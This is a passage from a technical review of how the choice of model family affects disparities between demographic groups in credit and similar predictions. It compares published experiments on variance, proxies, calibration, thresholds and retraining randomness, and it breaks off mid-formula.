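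How developers choose a penalty can add to this. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example where the model can use only one of two inputs, as happens when a penalty forces most weights to zero. With the first input, the model makes 25 errors, 20 in group A and 5 in group B. With the second, it makes 30 errors, 10 in group A and 20 in group B. A developer who minimises total error picks the first input, which gives group A twice as many errors as the second would.

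### Variance and averaging

Models from a flexible family fit their training data closely, so their predictions are least stable where data are scarce. Chen and colleagues expect this instability, called variance, to differ between groups when one group is smaller or its members' inputs are more varied. They tested the effect of sample size using the Adult dataset, which contains US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000. With a random forest, the gap in false-negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people.

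They model each group's error as a curve that falls towards a floor:

error(g, n) = α·n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training cases from the group, α and β describe how high the error starts and how quickly it falls, and δ is the bias and noise that more data can't remove. By extrapolating the curves, they estimated that with unlimited data the forest would still have a gap of about 4 points in false-negative rates and 8 points in false-positive rates. Each family has its own curves, so the family that treats a small group better could change as the data grow, for example from logistic regression at 1,000 records to boosted trees at 100,000.

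Greater model capacity does not consistently make predictions more or less fair. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives each group's error for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on squared weights, after a random transformation of the inputs, and compares one shared model with separate models for each group. When the model has more parameters than training cases and there are about as many input variables as cases, sharing a model can widen the gap in error between groups, especially if one group's outcomes are much noisier. The analysis covers a simplified model, but it gives a reason not to assume that the larger of two models is less fair.

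Random forests reduce variance by averaging many trees, which can benefit some groups more than others. If each tree has a 60% chance of classifying an applicant correctly and the trees err independently, a majority vote of several hundred trees will almost always be right. If the chance is 40%, the vote will almost always be wrong. Averaging therefore helps a group if most of its members are applicants whom each tree is likely to classify correctly, and harms a group if most are applicants whom each tree is likely to misclassify. It makes no difference for applicants on whom all the trees already agree.

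In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random seeds, averaged their predictions and compared the result with a typical single network across 15 combinations of prediction task and group. When the task was to tell from a photograph whether someone was over 40, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points but widened the true-positive-rate gap between men and women by 1.7 points. When the task was to predict gender, averaging narrowed the gap between age groups by 0.7 points. The changes were smaller on chest X-rays. The researchers traced the effect to differences between groups in how much the networks disagreed.

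The data were images and every member of an ensemble had the same configuration, so these effects may be larger or smaller for a random forest on loan records. The mechanism should still apply, because it depends only on disagreement among the models being averaged.

### Recovering group membership from other inputs

A model can still use information about group after the group column is deleted, if other columns are correlated with it. Suppose the lender in the reversed-slope example replaces g with a proxy, such as a type of neighbourhood, that matches the applicant's group 90% of the time. Logistic regression without an interaction makes the same decisions as before. A two-level tree splits on x and then on the proxy, and the lender approves 75% of repayers in each group, with an accuracy of 0.78. The proxy gives the tree most of the benefit of knowing the group.

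Here the recovery helps group B, but it can easily hurt it instead. Suppose group A repays 80% of the time and group B 70%, and the lender requires a score of at least 0.75 and has no other useful input. A model that can't distinguish the groups gives everyone the overall rate of 0.78, so the lender approves them all. If a model reconstructs membership from several weak proxies, it gives group B a score of 0.70, and the lender refuses everyone in that group. Families that combine many inputs can reconstruct membership better than a logistic regression without interactions.

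A flexible family may therefore change the disparity because it predicts repayment better or because it infers group membership. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) call the first route flexibility and the second triangulation, and distinguish them using traditional and machine-learning models of US mortgage default. A researcher can separate the two by giving both models race as an input. The flexible model then gains nothing by inferring race, so any remaining difference between the models must come from flexibility. In the original reversed-slope example, both families had the group column, so the tree's advantage came entirely from flexibility. In the version with the proxy, its advantage depended on both flexibility and triangulation.

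Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. When they put the predictions into a simple model of the credit market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between and within groups. They attribute the increase mainly to the models' flexibility, so removing neighbourhood and other proxies from the data would have undone only a small part of it.

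A more accurate model of repayment can harm a group. Suppose a logistic regression gives 100 borrowers the same 8% risk of default, while a random forest correctly separates them into 50 with a risk of 4% and 50 with a risk of 12%. The higher-risk borrowers now pay more interest. If most of them belong to group B, the gap in interest rates between groups widens, even though the forest is more accurate and doesn't use race. This is the opposite of the reversed-slope example, where the more flexible model removed a disparity. Whether flexibility widens or narrows the gap depends on which borrowers the simpler model misjudged, and a lender can find out only by measuring it.

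### Overconfident and underconfident scores

Naive Bayes distorts scores because it treats related inputs as separate evidence. Suppose 80% of applicants repay, so the odds of repayment are 4 to 1, and a missed bill is three times as common among defaulters as among repayers. An applicant with a missed bill then has repayment odds of 4 × 1/3, or a probability of 0.57. If two columns record the same missed bill, naive Bayes multiplies by 1/3 twice, which gives odds of 4/9 and a score of 0.31.

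At a threshold of 0.5, the correct calculation approves this applicant and naive Bayes rejects them. If 20% of group A and 40% of group B have missed a bill, and the lender has no other information, the duplicate column alone increases the gap in selection rates from zero to 20 percentage points.

Other families distort scores differently. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that naive Bayes pushed scores towards 0 and 1, while boosted trees pushed them away from both ends. Neural networks and bagged trees (random forests in which every split can use any input) gave well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of cases with a score of 0.8 were positive. According to scikit-learn, random forests, like boosted trees, seldom give scores near 0 or 1. A forest averages its trees' predictions, which can't be below 0, so a single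 tree that predicts more than 0 raises the score above 0.

These distortions most affect groups with many members close to the threshold. They are also the easiest of the differences between families to remove. In the missed-bill example, a threshold of 0.3 would restore the original decisions.

### Noise that no family can remove

Blattner and Nelson studied why US credit scores predict default less well for some groups. Using credit records for 50 million people, they found that a widely used score was 7% to 9% less predictive, by AUC, for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. If the cause were bias as the decomposition defines it, a better-fitting model should have narrowed this gap. They tried training a separate model for each group and giving the disadvantaged groups more weight in training. Neither meaningfully narrowed the gap, with either logistic regression or more advanced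 machine learning with hundreds of inputs.

Differences in the credit files themselves explained much more. Roughly half of the gap in predictive power was due to differences such as having few loans or a short history. Most of the rest was among people with no recorded default, which Blattner and Nelson think may partly reflect differences in how defaults get reported. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups cut the disparity in approval rates by about half. A lender whose scores have this problem may gain more from adding rent or utility payment records than from trying another model family.

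Noise also limits what a search can achieve without harm. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected error in both only if it gains new information or has more bias or variance than the optimal model. On the Adult data, one method of estimating noise put the unavoidable error rate at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. If a model family had shown equal error rates for men and women there, it would most likely have predicted women's incomes less accurately than it could have.

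In the same data, the random forest's false-negative rate among managers and executives was 41% for women and 16% for men. In all other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available inputs may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, a finer breakdown of managerial jobs could reduce the gap.

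## How much does disparity differ between families in published experiments?

The causes above could produce a large or negligible difference in disparity between two families. To judge its size, a lender needs to know how far apart the families' average disparities are and how much disparity varies among models within each family. If retraining a logistic regression can change its selection-rate gap by 10 percentage points, a single random forest with a gap 5 points smaller is weak evidence that forests tend to have smaller gaps.

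### Retraining three families thousands of times

Hays and colleagues measured both the distance and the spread in an experiment designed to test a rule for when to stop retraining. They used the Adult income data, a 2018 census survey of employment in Alabama, and 2017 mortgage applications from New York, where the favourable outcome was that the lender made the loan. In each dataset, they compared white people with everyone else.

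They drew a sample of 3,000 records from a dataset and trained 5,000 models per family on different random splits of it, and did this for 45 samples in total. They calculated each model's selection-rate gap on the complete dataset instead of a small test set, which removes most of the measurement error. The table gives the mean gap (0.098 means 9.8 percentage points), the standard deviation across models in brackets, and the mean accuracy.

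| Family | Adult: gap | Accuracy | Employment: gap | Accuracy | Mortgages: gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.098 (0.010) | 82.4% | 0.073 (0.015) | 78.0% | 0.300 (0.021) | 73.4% |
| Random forest | 0.060 (0.013) | 81.8% | 0.032 (0.014) | 81.0% | 0.192 (0.052) | 74.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0.109 (0.013) | 82.1% | 0.063 (0.013) | 80.8% | 0.194 (0.013) | 78.0% |

Suppose a developer trains one model from each of two families, with mean gaps m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. If the gaps are roughly normal and independent, the chance that the first model has the smaller gap is

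Φ( (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, the random forest would have a smaller gap than the logistic regression about 99% of the time on Adult, 98% on employment and 97% on mortgages. Boosted trees are less consistent. They would have a larger gap than logistic regression about three times in four on Adult, but a smaller one almost every time on mortgages. Between the forest and the boosted trees on mortgages, the result is a coin toss.

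Retraining alone would rarely close the larger of these differences. On all three datasets, a logistic regression whose gap is two standard deviations below the family's average still has a larger gap than the average forest. Within a single family on one dataset, though, Hays and colleagues observed that the highest and lowest gaps often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5. Forests trained on the mortgage data vary most. Two standard deviations below average, their gap is about 9 points, compared with 17 for boosted trees, even though the two families' average gaps are almost equal. Picking the forest with the lowest gap might reduce accuracy by about 5%.

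Considering accuracy as well as the gap changes which family a lender would want. On Adult, the three families are within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy, so choosing the forest for its smaller gap gives up almost no accuracy. On mortgages, boosted trees match the forest's average gap and are 3.2 points more accurate. Logistic regression has the largest average gap and the lowest accuracy there, so a lender that uses it out of habit could improve both by switching to boosted trees.

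In the same experiment, Hays and colleagues also retrained each family using Fairlearn, a Python library of methods that build fairness into training, with a limit of 0.2 on the selection-rate gap. On mortgages, this lowered the logistic regression's mean gap from 0.300 to 0.241. Switching to a forest or boosted trees without the constraint gave a smaller gap. A stricter limit would presumably have reduced the logistic regression's gap further, so the comparison overstates the advantage of changing family.

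These results come from one configuration per family. Hays and colleagues kept the default settings except for the forest, which had ten trees, each at most five questions deep. They caution that real lenders have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and expect retrained models to vary less at that scale.

### Mortgage data where the forest comes last

Samad and colleagues got a very different ranking using US mortgage applications from 2021. They trained one configuration of each of five families to predict whether the lender had denied the application. Since the public data don't show who later defaulted, they assumed every approved borrower repaid and every denied applicant would have defaulted.

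This study treats denial as the positive label, so the true-positive-rate gap is the difference between groups in the share of denied applicants whom the model also labels "denied". The false-positive-rate gap is the difference in the share of approved applicants whom the model labels "denied", and the precision gap is the difference in how often a "denied" label is correct. The table gives all three gaps between white and Black applicants, in percentage points. Its last two columns give the first two gaps between white applicants and all people of colour.

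| Family | True-positive gap, Black | False-positive gap, Black | Precision gap, Black | True-positive gap, people of colour | False-positive gap, people of colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 | 17 | 21 |

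The forest has by far the largest gaps in error rates and by far the smallest gap in precision. This is the conflict between measures that arises when base rates differ, and here it turns the least fair family into the fairest. The paper also has a column for "equal odds", which should average the first two gaps. It repeats the true-positive-rate gap instead, so it adds nothing to the comparison. (The average would be 8 points for logistic regression and 33.5 for the forest.)

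Naive Bayes's ranking depends on the comparison group. Its true-positive-rate gap between white and Black applicants is 14 points, the second largest of the five families. Between white applicants and all people of colour, the gap is zero, the smallest of the five. Pooling can hide a disparity if the gap for Black applicants is offset by an opposite gap for another group, such as Asian applicants. A lender that checked only the pooled figure would have chosen naive Bayes as the fairest family and missed the disparity for Black applicants.

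The forest was also the most accurate family, with a median accuracy just above 67%, and naive Bayes was the least accurate. Samad and colleagues then simulated a lender that approves applications, starting with those predicted to be safest, until it has lent $1 billion. The forest produced the highest expected loan value when race was not an input, but it denied more Black applicants than most of the other models. Naive Bayes with race as an input denied the fewest. Adding race reduced denials of Black applicants for the forest, the decision tree and naive Bayes, though a lender could not lawfully use race this way.

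In a poster on the study, Samad and colleagues attribute the disparities to structural differences between families. The tables can't establish that, because they contain one configuration per family and a single figure for each gap. They also lack standard deviations like those Hays and colleagues report, so we can't tell whether the 1-point difference between logistic regression and nearest neighbours would persist after retraining. The forest's lead of 10 points or more over every other family is much less likely to be due to chance.

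### Why the two studies rank forests differently

Both studies used mortgage data, but the forest had a much smaller gap than logistic regression in one and a much larger gap in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain this, and the published figures are enough to rule out some of them.

Only the middle of the ranking depends on which outcome is coded as positive. If approval were the positive label, the false-positive-rate column would become the true-positive-rate gap, since approving 43 points fewer of the creditworthy applicants in one group is the same as wrongly denying 43 points more. Naive Bayes and logistic regression would then switch places, with gaps of 5 and 10 points, and the forest would still be last.

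The choice of measure doesn't explain the forest's position either. Hays and colleagues measured the selection-rate gap, which Samad and colleagues do not tabulate, but the earlier identity for selection rates, applied to denials, gives a rough estimate. The gap in approval rates is the same size as the gap in denial rates. If lenders had actually denied the same share of each group, the gap in the model's denial rates would lie between the true-positive and false-positive gaps, which are 24 and 43 points apart between groups for the forest and 6 and 10 for logistic regression. All the gaps in the table have the same sign, so they don't cancel. The real shares differ between the groups, which would shift these ranges by some points, but probably not by enough to bring the forest below logistic regression.

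The comparison group does not explain it either. Hays and colleagues compared white people with everyone else, which is close to the people-of-colour comparison, in which the forest also ranks last.

Thresholds explain part of the forest's disparity. Samad and colleagues also report the gap in average scores, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For the forest, this gap is 13 points among denied applicants and 18 among approved applicants. For logistic regression, it is 2 points in both groups. Turning scores into decisions roughly doubles the forest's gap, but its gap in scores is already the largest. The decision tree's gaps are identical before and after applying the threshold, as they would be for a fully grown tree whose scores are all 0 or 1.

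The remaining differences are in the data and the settings, and they may leave the two forests with little in common beyond their model family. One study used data from New York in 2017 and the other used data from the whole country in 2021. They also used different inputs and sampled the records differently. Hays and colleagues used a small, shallow forest, while Samad and colleagues took their forest's settings from an earlier study of 2011 mortgages.

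### Ten thousand configurations on bank fraud

An older experiment, by Cruz and colleagues in 2021, avoids the problem of comparing one configuration with another. They searched five families: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, neural networks and LightGBM, a widely used version of boosted trees. Their data came from over 500,000 bank account applications in the European Union, about 1% of them fraudulent. They varied each family's hyperparameters and the share of fraud cases in the training data. They measured performance as the share of fraud caught while flagging less than 5% of honest applicants, and fairness as the ratio of false-positive rates between age groups.

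Each model family occupied a distinct region of the plot of fairness against performance, which Cruz and colleagues took as a hint that fairness may depend on the family. However, LightGBM generally did better than the other families on both measures. When the search also included decision trees trained under fairness constraints, every model on the Pareto frontier was LightGBM except one of those trees.

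The models on the frontier varied widely in fairness. Ordinary tuning for fraud detection selected models that caught 68.4% of fraud in the test data, with a false-positive-rate ratio of 0.35 on average. A version of Fairband, which also weighs fairness, selected models that caught 64.0% with a ratio of 0.74. The researchers estimated that the second group of models would approve 411 more honest older applicants a month. Every model that this version of Fairband selected was LightGBM. On these data, a bank needed to search across families to learn that boosted trees were the right family, and within that family to find the fairer models. A bank that already used boosted trees would have gained almost nothing in fairness from searching the other four families.

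This result did not hold on the Adult data, where Cruz and colleagues imagined a programme to help people who earn $50,000 or less. They measured performance as precision, and fairness as the ratio of true-positive rates between men and women. Neural networks and single decision trees had the best trade-offs. Random forests had worse trade-offs than LightGBM on both datasets, but the rest of the ranking differed.

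The task, the measure and the groups all differed between the two datasets, so the experiment doesn't show which difference moved the neural networks up the ranking. Still, the results show that a bank can't assume the best family for one problem will be best for the next. The set of families is also dated, since it includes no tabular foundation models.

### Accuracy in the worst-served group

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) ran the largest comparison in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, with more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight datasets. Four of the 17 were tree ensembles: random forests and three versions of boosted trees. The others were logistic regression, support vector machines (which separate the two outcomes with a boundary as far as possible from both), ordinary neural networks, and ten methods designed to make models fairer or more robust. Each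 dataset had two sensitive attributes, such as race and sex, which gave four subgroups.

They used two main measures of how well a model serves every group. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst, and accuracy disparity is the largest difference in accuracy between any two subgroups. In the loan example at the start, Model 1 is 84% accurate for group A and 75% for group B, so its worst-group accuracy is 75% and its accuracy disparity is 9 points. Model 2 has a worst-group accuracy of 77% and an accuracy disparity of 5 points.

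The tree ensembles matched or beat the methods designed for fairness and robustness on both measures, and on overall accuracy, across all eight datasets, even though they were trained only to minimise average error, without accounting for groups. Two of the specialised methods reached a higher worst-group accuracy, one on Adult and one on a small crime dataset, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ensembles were also less sensitive to their hyperparameters and needed much less computation. On the largest dataset, searching 12,000 configurations of XGBoost, one of the boosted-tree methods, took one day on a single processor, while searching 3,250 configurations of one robust neural network took 58 days of GPU time.

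Gardner and colleagues did not identify the cause, but they think the ensembles' high overall accuracy is the likely explanation. Overall and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and algorithms. They also mention that trees may be better suited to differences between subgroups, or that averaging many models may help. Comparisons with the specialised neural networks can't separate the effect of the family from that of the training method, because those networks' training methods need a smooth function to optimise and can't be applied to trees.

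For a lender concerned with disparate impact, the main limitation is the measure, because equal accuracy is not the same as equal selection rates. The logistic regression in the reversed-slope example selected half of each group, but it was 85% accurate for group A and 15% for group B. Across the study's models, correlations were strong between similar measures, such as the gap in selection rates and the gap in error rates, and weak between most others. The results support starting with tree ensembles when a developer wants good predictions for every group, but they are not evidence that tree ensembles approve different groups at similar rates.

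### Tabular foundation models

The newest family, tabular foundation models, works differently from the seven described at the start. Each model is a large neural network that its developers have already trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A lender gives the network past applications with their outcomes, along with a new application, and it predicts the new application's outcome in a single pass. The lender doesn't train anything and has few hyperparameters to tune.

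In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, with four ordinary families at default settings. They built 120 tasks from 2018 US census survey data by combining five prediction problems, eight states and three sensitive attributes (sex, race and age), and added 12 tasks from other well-known datasets. The table gives averages for accuracy, the selection-rate gap and the "error gap", the larger of the true-positive-rate and false-positive-rate gaps.

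| Model | 120 tasks: accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Error gap | 12 tasks: accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 0.120 | 0.140 | 79.6% | 0.101 | 0.097 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.145 | 79.3% | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 74.4% | 0.116 | 0.144 | 78.0% | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 0.113 | 0.147 | 78.6% | 0.102 | 0.112 |
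| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.107 | 0.134 | 78.4% | 0.099 | 0.115 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 0.106 | 0.139 | 73.2% | 0.065 | 0.078 |

The two foundation models are the most accurate, but Kenfack and colleagues overstate the results when they also call them the least fair. On the 120 tasks, all six selection-rate gaps lie within 1.5 points of each other, and the random forest has the largest error gap. On the 12 tasks, TabICLv2 has a smaller error gap than every ordinary family except nearest neighbours. Kenfack and colleagues attribute the standard deviations of the selection-rate gaps, about 0.11, to random seeds, but values that large look more like the spread across tasks. If so, the standard error of each average over 120 tasks is about 1 point, and most of the differences between families are too small to interpret.

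Families with averages this close can still differ greatly on individual tasks. Suppose logistic regression's gap is 5 points smaller than a forest's on half the tasks and 5 points larger on the other half. The two averages would be equal, but a lender that tested both families on its own task would get a gap 5 points smaller than if it had guessed wrong. The result is therefore evidence against preferring any one family by default, but not against comparing them.

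Training for fairness changed the averages much more than switching between ordinary families did. Kenfack and colleagues built a small foundation model, FairTFM, that is trained to predict the outcome while removing information about a user-chosen sensitive attribute. At its mildest setting in the 120-task table, it was about as accurate as logistic regression (72.9% against 72.8%), with a selection-rate gap of 7.7 points instead of 10.7. It would beat logistic regression in a pooled search, though it was 4 points less accurate than the ordinary foundation models.

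An older method, adding fairness constraints to boosted trees, also did well. On the 12 tasks, its best setting reduced the selection-rate gap from 10.0 to 6.2 points, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. However, it worsened the ranking of cases by risk, lowering AUC from 0.80 to 0.70. That matters more to a lender that uses scores to set interest rates than to one that only approves or refuses loans.

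*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) compared an ordinary TabPFN and a version with extra training against logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network on four datasets. It called the fairness gains "moderate and inconsistent". In the heart-disease data, a more accurate family looked fairer on one measure and less fair on another. Between age groups, logistic regression had a selection-rate gap of 23 points and an error gap of 20, with 84% accuracy. The TabPFN with extra training had gaps of 35 and 3 points, with 99% accuracy. A perfect model would have no error gap, and its selection-rate gap would equal the real difference in disease rates between the groups. However, the dataset has only 303 patients, so a few people could account for much of the difference in error gaps.

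On a bank's customer data, with education as the sensitive attribute, the error gap was 58 points for logistic regression and 9 for the ordinary TabPFN. This is one of the largest differences between families in any of these studies. The usual US measure of disparate impact would not have shown it, because both models had a selection-rate gap of 10 points.

The results for small samples conflict. Liu and colleagues report that with 500 training records from Adult, TabPFN had a clearly smaller selection-rate gap than the ordinary families. But in a separate experiment with unbiased samples of the same size, TabPFN's gap was 16 points and the random forest's was 12. After Liu and colleagues removed 70% of certain subgroups from the training data, such as women who work long hours, TabPFN's gap on Adult rose to 23 points and the forest's to 16. TabPFN's pre-training on artificial tables evidently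 did not compensate for people missing from the lender's records.

The choice of past records shown to a foundation model can affect fairness. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a separate classifier to predict each person's group and kept only the records where its prediction was uncertain. This improved fairness consistently across three foundation models, with little loss of accuracy. A lender using this family could tune the selection of records much as it would tune a hyperparameter.

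### Which findings recur

Tree ensembles are strong candidates in most of the experiments. Boosted trees gave nearly all the best trade-offs on bank fraud, had the best combination of accuracy and selection-rate gap on the New York mortgages, and were among the best for worst-group accuracy. The main exception is the Adult dataset in the study by Cruz and colleagues. Foundation models now predict better on many small and medium-sized tables, but they have not been consistently fairer.

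Models with a small selection-rate gap often predict poorly. In the study by Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, nearest neighbours had the smallest gap on both sets of tasks and also the lowest accuracy. Liu and colleagues created a more extreme case by adding a misleading input to the heart data, which was associated with disease in the training data and with its absence in the test data. Logistic regression then had a selection-rate gap of only 7 points, but its accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. The New York mortgages were an exception, as logistic regression had both the lowest accuracy and the largest gap. Still, the pattern is a good reason to set an accuracy floor before comparing families.

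The position of the random forest does not recur at all.

| Study | Forest settings | Measure | Forest's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hays and colleagues | Ten trees, depth at most 5 | Selection-rate gap | Smallest of three on Adult and employment; level with boosted trees on mortgages |
| Liu and colleagues, unbiased small samples | 50 trees, depth at most 5 | Selection-rate gap | Smallest on Adult and on law-student data |
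| Kenfack and colleagues | Library defaults | Selection-rate gap | Third smallest of six on 120 tasks; largest on 12 tasks, by a tiny margin |
| Samad and colleagues | Taken from an earlier study | Error-rate gaps | Largest of five |
| Cruz and colleagues | Searched | Error-rate ratios, with performance | Worse than boosted trees |
| Gardner and colleagues | Searched | Worst-group accuracy, accuracy disparity | Among the best |

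Among the forests in this table, the shallow ones have the smallest selection-rate gaps. Forests grown without a depth limit, which is scikit-learn's default, showed no advantage. A shallow forest averages many trees that each make few splits, so it gives most people a score near the overall rate. On Adult, where about a quarter of people earn over $50,000, few scores would pass 0.5, and the forest would select few people from any group. If two groups' selection rates fall from 20% and 10% to 12% and 6%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the ratio stays the same. Where most outcomes are favourable, a shallow forest would instead approve nearly everyone, which also narrows the gap.

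This explanation is a conjecture, because the tables of Hays and colleagues give gaps and accuracy but not selection rates. Researchers could test it directly by training shallow and deep forests on the same mortgage records, then comparing them with the other families at thresholds that approve the same share of applicants.

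## Are those differences due to the family or to tuning, thresholds and chance?

A shallow forest and a logistic regression differ in family, but also in how much tuning they received, how many people they select at a threshold of 0.5, and how chance in the training sample affected them. Before attributing a gap to the family, a researcher should give every family the same raw inputs and similar tuning effort, set thresholds so that each model approves the same share of applicants, and repeat the comparison over many seeds and splits. Few of the published experiments do all of this.

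### Matching the threshold rule

Suppose eight people apply for a loan. Model P gives the four applicants in group A scores of 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, and the four in group B scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.58. Model Q scores each person 0.10 lower, so the ranking is the same.

| Rule | Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | P | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |
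| Threshold of 0.5 | Q | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Approve five people | P or Q | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, Q looks twice as unfair as P, but a lender who lowered Q's threshold to 0.4 would make the same decisions as with P. Naive Bayes, forests and boosted trees each distort scores differently, so when families are compared at 0.5, a difference in score scale can look like a difference in how they rank people.

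The gap can change with the approval rate even when the ranking of applicants stays the same. If the lender approves four people instead of five, the gap under both models rises to 0.50. One family can therefore have the smaller gap at one approval rate and the larger gap at another, so it is more useful to compare families at the rates the lender expects to use. In fraud detection, the models should instead be compared when they flag the same share of honest customers.

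*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows how large the effect of the threshold can be on real records. At a threshold of 0.5, an ordinary model trained on a version of the Adult income data with altered base rates had a selection-rate gap of 24 points and a true-positive-rate gap of 39. At 0.22, the threshold that maximised the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, the first gap rose by 16 points to 40 and the second fell by 11 to 28. Accuracy dropped from 84% to 78%. Both changes in the gaps are larger than many of the differences between families in the last section.

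### Comparable tuning and suitable preprocessing

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), who developed *FairPrep*, a framework for running fairness experiments, inspected the code of an earlier benchmark. The code tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary models at their default settings. It also chose hyperparameters by their results on the test set.

To test the effect of tuning, Schelter and colleagues ran logistic regression and decision trees on the German Credit data, with and without tuning, and combined them with several fairness methods. The search covered 12 settings for logistic regression and 72 for the tree. Across 1,344 runs with 16 random seeds, tuning often raised accuracy and also reduced the spread in fairness. They suspect that much of the instability in earlier studies came from untuned models. However, they present their results only as scatter plots and don't estimate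 how much of the spread tuning removed. Each test set also held only 200 people, so a lot of chance variation must have remained.

Model families should start from the same information, but each should get the preprocessing it needs. A second experiment used 118 records of firefighters' promotion exams and left the numeric inputs on their original scales. This didn't affect decision trees, but logistic regression, trained in many small steps, often ended up less than 50% accurate. A researcher who gave both families the same unscaled inputs would have blamed logistic regression for a fault in how the data was prepared.

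The choice of tuning budget can also affect the comparison. Gardner and colleagues needed far less computing time to tune boosted trees than to tune a robust neural network. A study can reasonably give each family either the same number of configurations or the same computing time, but equal computing time strongly favours trees, so the study should state which rule it used.

Rankings based on one configuration can easily change when the configuration does. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examined seven training methods designed to reduce disparity. One had ranked best in an earlier benchmark that tested all seven at a single hyperparameter setting. With different batch sizes, learning rates and network architectures, other methods matched or beat it on the Adult data. After tuning, several methods offered competitive trade-offs on almost every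 dataset, and on German Credit all seven did. The study compared training methods rather than model families, but rankings of families based on one configuration each could change in the same way, including the two conflicting mortgage rankings.

### Retraining variation and arbitrary predictions

Even a well-tuned configuration gives different models when its training data change slightly. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues resampled each training set 101 times, trained a model on each resample and compared the models' decisions about the same test cases. If B₀ of the B models predict "no" for a person and B₁ predict "yes", the person's self-consistency is

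SC = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

This is the chance that two models picked at random agree. It equals 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

One of their datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of defendants in Florida, including whether police arrested them again within two years. With random forests, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so their predictions were effectively coin tosses. The average disparities were still small. With logistic regression, the mean gap in false-positive rates between white and other defendants was 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. In a single comparison on these data, one family could easily appear 3 points fairer than another by chance alone.

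Cooper and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that most common benchmarks are close to fair once one accounts for this variation. This conclusion calls for caution because their ensemble makes no prediction for the cases on which its models disagree most, so a lender, for example, would still have to decide those cases some other way. At a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, the simpler version of the ensemble would make no prediction for almost half of the COMPAS cases.

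Their error rates also seem to use an unusual denominator. They report that forests on the Adult data had false-negative rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, whereas Chen and colleagues found rates above 40% for women with the same family and dataset. The lower figures are probably shares of all women and all men, rather than of those who earn over $50,000. If so, the gap between them can't be compared with ordinary gaps in false-negative rates and may make disparities look smaller.

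Finally, the conclusion applies only to error rates. Using New York mortgage records from 2017, Cooper and colleagues found a false-negative gap of about 1 point between Hispanic and other applicants. Hays and colleagues also used New York mortgage records from 2017, and found selection-rate gaps of 19 to 30 points between white people and everyone else, averaged over thousands of models. Chance can't explain gaps that remain after averaging over so many models.

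Families differ in where their randomness comes from, so changing the random seed affects some more than others. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network 50 times on one fixed split of US income data. The order of the training cases caused nearly all the variation in fairness, and the random starting weights caused very little. A logistic regression that has fully converged gives the same weights whatever the seed, so if a researcher varied only the seed, its fairness would not change while the network's would. Varying the data split exposes both models to the same source of chance.

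The test set also adds uncertainty. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for single logistic regressions. On mortgage data, one model had a 9.4-point gap in selection rates by race, with an interval of 7.7 to 13.5. Its gap in error rates was 14.3 points, with an interval of 8.4 to 34.5. Many of the differences in the last section would fit inside an interval that wide.

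Testing both families on the same people reduces this problem, because only applicants on whom the models disagree can change the difference between their gaps. With the 600 and 400 applicants in the earlier lending example, each selection-rate gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between the gaps of two models tested on separate samples has a standard error of about 4.2 points. If the models share a test set and agree on 90% of the applicants, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2 points.

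### How much of the variation belongs to the family?

The figures from Hays and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If each family has the same number of models, the share of variance in the gap that lies between families is

share = variance of the family means / (variance of the family means + average variance within a family)

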